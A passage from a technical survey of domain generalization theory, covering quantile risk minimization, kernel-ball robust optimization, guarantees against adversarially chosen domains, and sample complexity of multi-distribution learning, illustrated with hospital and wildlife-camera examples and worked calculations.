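The min-max rule guards against the worst source domain, which may be too cautious if that domain is very unusual. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, let the developer choose what share q = 1 − γ of domains the guarantee should cover, and then minimise the threshold:

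$$\min_{w,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad P_{D\sim\nu}\{L_D(w)\le t\}\ge q.$$

The lowest possible t for a given model is the q-quantile of its loss across domains, known in finance as value at risk. Setting q = 1 gives the worst case, and q = 0.5 gives the median. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same definition.

The EQRM algorithm computes a model's loss on each source domain, fits a smooth distribution to those losses, and adjusts the model's weights to lower that distribution's q-quantile. Smoothing allows for new domains with a higher loss than any source domain. In the simplest version, the fitted distribution is normal, and the quantile is the mean loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation.

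Suppose a model has an error rate of 5% at four source hospitals and 30% at a fifth. The mean error is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.112, so the estimated 90% quantile is 0.10 + 1.28 × 0.112 = 0.24. A model with 20% error at all five has an estimated quantile of 0.20 for every q. Under EQRM, the uneven model scores better at q = 0.5, and the even one scores better at any q above about 0.81.

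As q approaches 1, the multiple grows without limit, so the algorithm favours models with equal losses on all source domains. For linear models with squared error, Eastwood and colleagues give conditions under which this yields the predictor that uses only the causes of the label.

EQRM and the min-max rule give different results on Colored MNIST. The highest training-domain error rate is 20% for a classifier that uses colour and 25% for one that uses shape, so minimising the highest error rate selects the colour classifier, which fails in the test domain. GroupDRO, which minimises the highest training-domain loss, reached 29.0% accuracy there, while EQRM reached 71.4%. The failure doesn't contradict Theorem 4.1, since the test domain isn't drawn from the same meta-distribution as the training domains.

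EQRM's success on Colored MNIST is not evidence that q works as a probability. The values of q tried ranged from $1-e^{-100}$ to $1-e^{-1000}$. Taken literally, even the lowest would mean that fewer than one domain in 10⁴³ has a loss above the bound, which can't be established from two training domains. The settings were also chosen using data from the test domain. EQRM reached only 53.4% accuracy when it didn't start from a model trained by ERM.

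A better test is iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs in which each camera location is a domain. It has 243 training domains and 48 test domains. The table shows the loss on the test domains.

| Method | Mean | Median | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
| CORAL | 1.27 | 0.73 | 2.66 | 4.50 | 4.98 |
| EQRM, q = 0.50 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
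| EQRM, q = 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, q = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

Training with q = 0.90 gave the lowest 90% quantile, and q = 0.99 the lowest 99% quantile. But q = 0.90 also gave a lower median than q = 0.50, which targets the median. With only 48 test domains, the 99% quantile depends on the worst one or two cameras. EQRM also had a lower mean loss than ERM, which is designed to minimise the mean. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the test cameras may be too few or may not come from the same distribution as the training cameras.

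On OGB-MolPCBA, a molecular dataset with more than 40,000 test domains, ERM had the lowest mean loss, 0.051 compared with 0.053 for EQRM at q = 0.99. EQRM reduced the highest loss from 16.04 to 7.16 and the 99% quantile from 0.49 to 0.46. The domains contain fewer than four molecules on average, so the highest loss may reflect a few unusual molecules more than a difficult domain.

A quantile doesn't measure how large the loss is in the domains beyond it. A model that is always right at 75% of hospitals and always wrong at the rest has a 75% quantile of zero. The superquantile averages the loss over the worst domains, so it would be 1 for the worst quarter of hospitals. Eastwood and colleagues discuss the superquantile as an alternative objective.

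### Can the source domains reveal the quantile?

EQRM estimates a quantile of the loss from the training domains, so the developer needs to know how far that estimate can be from the true quantile. Eastwood and colleagues state a theorem that, given enough domains and examples, the two are close for every model in a class at once. The detailed version of the theorem fails for classes that can memorise the training domains, as the following counterexample, which is not in their paper, shows.

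Suppose there are infinitely many hospitals, each of which stamps its images with its own name. For every finite list of hospitals, the class contains a model that is always right at the listed hospitals and always wrong elsewhere, so whichever hospitals supply the data, some model makes no errors on them and fails at practically every new one. According to the theorem, with 10,000 source hospitals, the chance that at least one model's estimated 90% quantile lies below its true 40% quantile is less than one in 10¹⁴, but in this example it always happens.

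The mistake is in the union bound, which counts the possible distributions of losses instead of the models that produce them. A single number, the share of source hospitals with no errors, describes each distribution here, so there are few to count. But a different model produces the perfect record for each draw of hospitals. The domain shattering dimension accounts for these different models, and it is infinite for this class.

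The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a valid bound for a finite list of models by limiting the largest difference between the measured distribution function of losses and the true one. For one model chosen in advance, 738 independent hospitals are enough to keep this difference within 0.05 with 95% probability. At least 85% of all hospitals then have losses no higher than the measured 90% quantile. The same guarantee for the best of 1,000 models requires 2,120 hospitals. With 100 hospitals and one model, the guarantee covers at least 76% of all hospitals instead of 85%.

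Dong and colleagues raise a related objection to quantile risk minimisation. Its definition treats the model as fixed and considers only the randomness of the target domains, whereas their formulation also includes the randomness of the source domains and of training. They therefore question whether losses on the source domains, to which the model was fitted, can stand in for losses on new ones, and the memorising class shows that this concern is serious.

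However, it applies to any method that evaluates a model on its training domains, and it can be avoided. Theorem 4.1 of Dwork, Hu and Shao covers the trained model because it holds for every model in the class. A developer can also keep 59 independent hospitals out of training and model selection. With 95% confidence, at least 95% of all hospitals then have a loss no higher than the highest loss among those 59.

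Dong and colleagues also object that EQRM has to estimate a smooth distribution, which is hard with few source domains, while their method, IDM, needs only two. Eastwood and colleagues accept that q loses its precise meaning when there are few domains, but say it still controls how cautious the model is. However, a method that can run with two domains does not necessarily have a guarantee with two. IDM's penalties are only proxies for the information terms in inequality (3), while EQRM minimises a quantity that the developer can calculate.

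The two approaches also make different assumptions about the domains. Quantile risk minimisation assumes that source and target domains are independent draws from one distribution, whereas Dong and colleagues allow the source domains to depend on each other. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that real hospitals share funders and service providers, and propose training on data from 100 randomly selected US hospitals before deploying the model at all US hospitals. The test with 59 hospitals remains valid when they are sampled without replacement from such a list, because a model that is bad at more than 5% of the list is even less likely to meet the threshold at all 59 than it would be with independent draws.

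Dong and colleagues bound the gap between average loss on training domains and loss on an unseen domain. This gap is zero even for a model that guesses by coin toss, so a small gap doesn't rule out a useless model. A developer who looks at a quantile of the error rate across domains can see that such a model is useless, because every quantile is 0.5.

### Robust decisions over a set of distributions

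A developer can also build a set that contains most of the distributions likely to occur and prepare for the worst one in the set. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to decisions such as how much of a new coffee product to stock when only sales of similar products are available. A new hospital faces the same problem when it has to allocate resources before it has any patient records. As before, the source distributions and the new one are independent draws from a meta-distribution.

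The method represents each distribution by a single point, its kernel mean embedding, which is the average of a large set of features over that distribution. With a suitable kernel, different distributions always have different points. Li and colleagues then fit a ball around the points $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_m$ of the source distributions by choosing a centre c, a radius R and allowances $s_i\ge0$ that minimise

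$$R^2+\frac{1}{m\omega}\sum_{i=1}^m s_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\mu_i-c\|^2\le R^2+s_i.$$

The setting ω is the largest share of source distributions that the ball may leave out. The ball can therefore exclude outliers, unlike a set made of all mixtures of the sources, in which one very unusual product can make every decision overcautious.

Theorem 7 concerns source distributions that the developer knows exactly. After adding a > 0 to the squared radius, the probability that a new distribution lies outside the ball is at most

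$$\omega+\frac{2(B\sqrt C+B_0)}{a\sqrt m}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sources. C is the largest value of the kernel, and B and B₀ are constants for which the theorem gives no numbers.

If the new distribution lies inside the ball, its expected loss can't exceed the highest expected loss over the ball. This holds for every possible decision at once, because whether the distribution lies inside doesn't depend on the decision. The guarantee therefore doesn't require measuring the complexity of the class of decisions, unlike the bounds based on G. However, the highest expected loss over the ball may be much higher than the expected loss on any distribution that actually occurs.

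The bound also needs many source distributions. At δ = 0.05, the last term alone is 0.12 for 100 sources, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 600. For a Gaussian kernel, C is 1 and the squared distance between two points is at most 2. If B + B₀ were 1 and a were 0.5, the middle term would be 0.4 for 100 sources, and reducing it to 0.05 would take 6,400. In experiments on stock ordering and investment portfolios, Li and colleagues report that the method outperforms others with a small or moderate number of sources, so it may work well where its guarantee is vacuous.

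In practice, the developer has only a sample from each source. Theorem 8 states the same bound for a ball fitted to samples, and Theorem 9 states that the share of new distributions inside the ball approaches at least 1 − ω as the number of sources grows, even if each sample stays small. A counterexample not in the paper shows that neither theorem holds in general.

Suppose every product sells 10 cups on 91% of days. On the other days, half of the products sell 11 cups and the other half sell 9. The developer has one day's sales for each product and sets ω = 0.1. About 91% of the sources look like products that always sell 10 cups, so the ball can be very small and exclude all the others. For a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 10 cups, the ball's squared radius is 0.00006, but every product's true distribution lies at a squared distance of 0.00013 from the centre. So every new product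 falls outside the ball, and outside the enlarged ball too if a is small enough, even though the bound in Theorem 8 approaches 10% as sources are added.

If all samples are the same size, Theorem 7 does apply to the samples themselves, because they are independent draws too. The ball then covers a new product's sample of that size, which is close to the product's true distribution only when the samples are large.

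## Guarantees when an adversary chooses the domains

The guarantees for most domains assume that the new hospital comes from the same population as the source hospitals. A small rural hospital may not, because training data often comes from large research centres. *Representation via Representations* (Deng, Ding and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for medical forecasting in remote areas, but still treats the domains as random draws. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork and colleagues) drops that assumption and lets an adversary choose both the source domains and the target.

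*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that know every label in a finite training region and must predict every label outside it. If there are infinitely many inputs and at least three candidate predictors, an adversary can make any learner fail, whatever the size of the training region, by choosing which inputs the region contains. With two possible labels, at least two of any three predictors agree on each input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. The adversary can train the learner on any finite number of those inputs and test it where the pair differs, as in the earlier example of two possible targets.

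### Competing with the predictors that survive

Dwork and colleagues therefore set a competitive goal. They assume that the class contains a universal predictor, with an error rate of at most α on every source domain but not necessarily on the target. The developer chooses a threshold β that is higher than α. Each source domain then rules out every predictor whose error rate there exceeds β, and the predictors that survive on all m domains form the benchmark set $\mathcal H_\beta$. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model ĥ must satisfy

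$$L_t(\hat h)\le\max_{h\in\mathcal H_\beta}L_t(h)+\varepsilon$$

for every possible target at once. In other words, it must do at least as well as the worst survivor, apart from a small slack ε.

Suppose α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, and the class contains three tumour detectors. One relies on the shape of cell nuclei, one on stain colour and one on a stamp in the image.

| Detector | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Hospital D | Target |
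|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclei | 4% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Stain | 2% | 3% | 8% | 25% | 40% |
| Stamp | 1% | 2% | 30% | 35% | 50% |

With data from only A and B, all three detectors remain possible, and the guarantee allows a target error of 50% plus ε. Adding data from hospital C rules out the stamp detector, which lowers the limit to 40%, and adding data from D rules out the stain detector, which lowers it to 6%. More patients from A and B would not have ruled out either detector, because both work at those hospitals.

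The goal refers to the worst survivor because the source data give no reason to prefer one survivor to another. If β equals α, even a developer who knew the source distributions exactly could not tell which survivor is the universal predictor.

When the sources are uninformative, the guarantee is vacuous. In the earlier example of identical hospitals and a target that reverses every label, it permits an error rate of 1. The developer cannot detect this without labelled target data, which are needed to calculate the right side of the inequality.

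Unlabelled data from the target domain allow a different guarantee. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that may abstain on some examples. It has a low error rate on an arbitrary test distribution and rarely abstains on inputs like those in training, but it may abstain on most examples from the target domain.

### How many labelled examples the sources must supply

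For α < β < 1/4, with ε and δ also below 1/4 and a VC dimension d of at least 10 log m, the number of labelled examples needed from all source domains together is

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\,m\,\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big),$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. This is the requirement for the hardest classes of VC dimension at most d, and easier classes may need far fewer examples.

The first factor is roughly the number of patients needed to distinguish an error rate of α from one of β. An error rate near β, measured on N patients, has a standard error of about $\sqrt{\beta/N}$, which must be smaller than β − α. For α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, the factor is 40. With 50 source hospitals and d = 100, the requirement is 40 × 50 × 100 = 200,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

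A stricter threshold leaves fewer survivors but requires more data. Lowering β to 0.06 raises the factor from 40 to 600 and the data requirement to 3 million.

The learner that achieves this rate estimates every predictor's error rate at every source hospital, rejects any predictor with an estimate above a cut-off between α and β, and returns any one that remains. With enough data, it keeps the universal predictor and rejects every predictor outside the benchmark set. The learner must search the whole class, and Dwork and colleagues do not consider how much computation that takes.

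### The hidden predictor

The lower bound uses a class of predictors in which data from each hospital can reveal only that hospital's share of the bad ones. One hidden predictor has an error rate of α at every hospital. The others form m groups of K, and the predictors in group i have an error rate just above β at hospital i and α at every other hospital. With three hospitals, the error rates are as follows.

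| Predictors | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden predictor | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Group 1 | just over 10% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Group 2 | 5% | just over 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Group 3 | 5% | 5% | just over 10% | 50% |

Each input is a string of bits, one for each predictor, and each predictor outputs its own bit. At the target, the bits are independent coin tosses and the correct label is the hidden predictor's bit. The hidden predictor is the only survivor and makes no errors at the target, so the learned model's target error must be at most ε. Any two predictors disagree on half of the target's inputs, so a model with an error rate below 1/4 is closer to the hidden predictor than to any other. A learner that succeeds has therefore identified the hidden predictor, which is also why ε does not appear in the formula.

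Suppose the learner knows the members of every group except group i. It still has to find the hidden predictor among K + 1 candidates, and only patients from hospital i help. Identifying one candidate takes about log K nats of information. Each patient from hospital i provides at most 0.017 nats, the KL divergence between error rates of 5% and 10%. The same argument applies to every hospital, which produces the factor m.

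The following figures for 50 hospitals and d = 100 are our own calculations, not the paper's. To succeed 95% of the time, the learner needs an average of about 3,700 patients per hospital, or 185,000 in total. About 7,300 per hospital, or 365,000 in total, are enough to test every predictor in this class with a cut-off of about 6%. The formula's 200,000 is therefore a reasonable guide here, even though it leaves out the constants.

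The lower bound still holds if the learner uses earlier data to choose which hospital to sample next, or returns a model from outside the class. It also needs only one target, which the adversary fixes before any data arrive.

### Tolerating failure at a few hospitals

Under the strict benchmark, a single unusual hospital can rule out a predictor that works everywhere else. Dwork and colleagues also define a relaxed benchmark, which keeps every predictor whose error rate exceeds β on at most a fraction γ of the source domains. For γ between 1/m and 1/4, the requirement becomes

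$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\cdot\frac1\gamma\,\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big),$$

again up to constants and logarithms. With γ = 0.1, the earlier example needs 40 × 10 × 100 = 40,000 examples instead of 200,000. The figure would be the same with 5,000 source hospitals.

The guarantee does not depend on the number of hospitals because a predictor outside the relaxed benchmark fails at many of them. It fails at six or more of the 50 hospitals, so a randomly chosen hospital has at least a 12% chance of being one where it fails. One of the paper's two learners repeatedly picks a random hospital, draws a small batch of patients and checks which predictors have an error rate above (α + β)/2 on that batch. It returns the predictor that exceeds this cut-off least often. In this example, the batches are large enough that the universal predictor exceeds the cut-off in fewer than 0.4% of them, while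 a predictor outside the benchmark does so in more than 9%.

The other learner tests each predictor's average error on every possible set of six hospitals. There are about 15.9 million such sets, but it can reuse the same patients for many of them, so the number of labelled examples it needs stays manageable.

The matching lower bound repeats the hidden-predictor construction with eight different hospitals, each of which appears at least six times in the list of 50. A predictor that is bad at one of the eight is therefore bad at six or more of the 50, so the relaxed benchmark excludes it. The same calculation now gives about 30,000 examples instead of 185,000.

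Relaxing the benchmark also weakens the guarantee, because it rules out fewer predictors. In the table of tumour detectors, allowing failure at one hospital in four brings back the stain detector and raises the limit on target error from 6% to 40%. Relaxing the benchmark makes sense when a developer suspects that a few sources are anomalous and expects predictors that work at the rest to work at the target. The theorem still assumes that some predictor does well at every source, including the anomalous ones.

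### Fewer labels when the domains are random

The relaxed benchmark also reduces the number of labels needed when the source domains are drawn at random. The min-max learner in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization* requires accurate estimates of every predictor's error on every source domain, which takes about m·d labels in total when the error margins are constant. Dwork and colleagues need only about d labels when γ, α and β are constant.

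They show that with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor h in the relaxed benchmark satisfies

$$P_{D\sim\nu}\{L_D(h)>\beta+\eta\}\le\gamma+C\big(\sqrt{\gamma a}+a\big),\qquad a=\frac{G\log^2(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}.$$

Here η is an extra margin, G is the domain shattering dimension and C is an unspecified constant. The limit on the share of bad domains can't fall below γ, so a developer who wants a smaller share must choose a smaller γ and collect more labels. With 1,000 source hospitals, γ = 0.025 and the earlier values of α, β and d, the relaxed route needs about 160,000 labels, compared with 4 million for the strict benchmark.

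But the learner doesn't need fewer hospitals. With 1,000 hospitals, G = 10 and δ = 0.05, a is 0.58, and the theorem limits the share of bad hospitals only to 0.73, even if C is 1. The theorem also covers each surviving predictor separately. Different survivors may fail at different hospitals, so the share of hospitals that are bad for at least one survivor could exceed the limit.

### A small labelled sample from the target

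A developer might expect a few labelled patients from the target to replace many source patients. Dwork and colleagues prove that in the worst case they don't. The source requirement stays the same, up to a constant factor, until the number of labelled target examples reaches a constant multiple of

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With about d/ε² target examples, a learner can train on the target alone and ignore the sources. If every survivor has zero error at the target, about d/ε examples are enough. For d = 100 and ε = 0.05, the two thresholds are 40,000 and 2,000 examples, leaving out constants and the logarithm.

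The proof makes the target labels noisy, so each one reveals little about the hidden predictor. Suppose ε = 0.05 and the hidden predictor is right for just over 60% of target patients, while the others are right for half. Each target label then provides at most about 0.020 nats of information. By the earlier calculation, 500 target labels lower the bound on source examples only from 185,000 to about 155,000. With about 3,100 target labels, the bound falls to zero, because each target label helps with all 50 hospitals' identification problems, while a source label helps with only one. So collecting a few thousand target labels may be a better use of effort than adding tens of thousands of source labels.

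Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, find a similar pattern when they assume a link between source and target. They mostly assume that the same classifier is best in both domains, and they measure the link by a transfer exponent ρ, defined so that a classifier's excess error at the target, raised to the power ρ, is at most a constant times its excess error at the source. The best possible rate is then the rate achievable from the more informative sample alone.

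For d = 10, ρ = 2 and equally noisy labels in both domains, 100,000 source examples help about as much as 1,000 target examples, ignoring constant factors. A developer doesn't usually know ρ, and comparing the two classifiers on held-out target data can give a much slower rate. Hanneke and Kpotufe achieve the best rate without knowing ρ by minimising target error among classifiers with low source error.

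### Learning only for the observed domains

In multi-distribution learning, the learner has to do well on the m domains that supply its data and is not tested on a new one. The usual goal is a worst-case error rate within ε of the best that any single predictor in the class achieves across those domains. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* that this takes about $(d+m)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) reached nearly the same rate at about the same time. With d = 100, m = 50 and ε = 0.05, $(d+m)/\varepsilon^2$ is 60,000 examples, compared with 2 million for learning each domain separately.

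In each round of Zhang and colleagues' game-like algorithm, the learner finds a predictor with low error on a weighted mixture of the domains. The algorithm then raises the weights of the domains where that predictor does badly. The final model uses a predictor chosen at random from these rounds.

Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, show that label noise can make even this easier problem expensive. On a single domain with a constant level of noise, a learner needs about d/ε examples when the class contains the best possible classifier. With m domains that share that classifier, the requirement is at least of order

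$$\frac d\varepsilon+m\min\Big\{\frac1{\varepsilon^2},\frac d\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

For d = 1,000, m = 50 and ε = 0.01, this is 600,000, while (d + m)/ε would be 105,000. The extra examples are used to check each domain, since it takes many to tell an error rate of 25% from one of 26%.

The hidden-predictor class shows why low error on the observed domains isn't enough for the adversarial goal. With 50 hospitals, a predictor picked at random from that class, without using any data, has an expected error rate of about 5.1% at every source hospital, because only one predictor in 50 is bad at any given hospital. A majority vote of all the predictors is almost always right at the sources, where their errors are independent. At the target, both the random choice and the vote are wrong about half the time.

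Multi-distribution learning also needs more examples when the learner must output a single predictor from the class. Zhang and colleagues prove that it can then take on the order of $md/\varepsilon^2$ examples, though the constant in their lower bound is only 1/240,000. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) shows that converting a random mixture into one fixed predictor is computationally hard in general.

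There is one case in which the cheaper methods do meet the adversarial goal. If every majority vote of predictors in the class also belongs to the class, and β is more than 2α, Dwork and colleagues need only about

$$\frac{d+m+\log(1/\delta)}{(\beta-2\alpha)^2}$$

examples. A vote is wrong only when at least half of its members are wrong, so its error rate is at most twice their average. The vote therefore survives at every source and belongs to the benchmark set. With d = 100, m = 50 and β = 0.10, this route takes about 42,000 examples for α = 0.02, compared with 78,000 by the general formula. For α = 0.04, it takes 375,000 compared with 139,000, so the general method is cheaper. Adding votes to a class can also weaken the guarantee itself, because a vote that is right at every source and wrong at the target then counts as a survivor.
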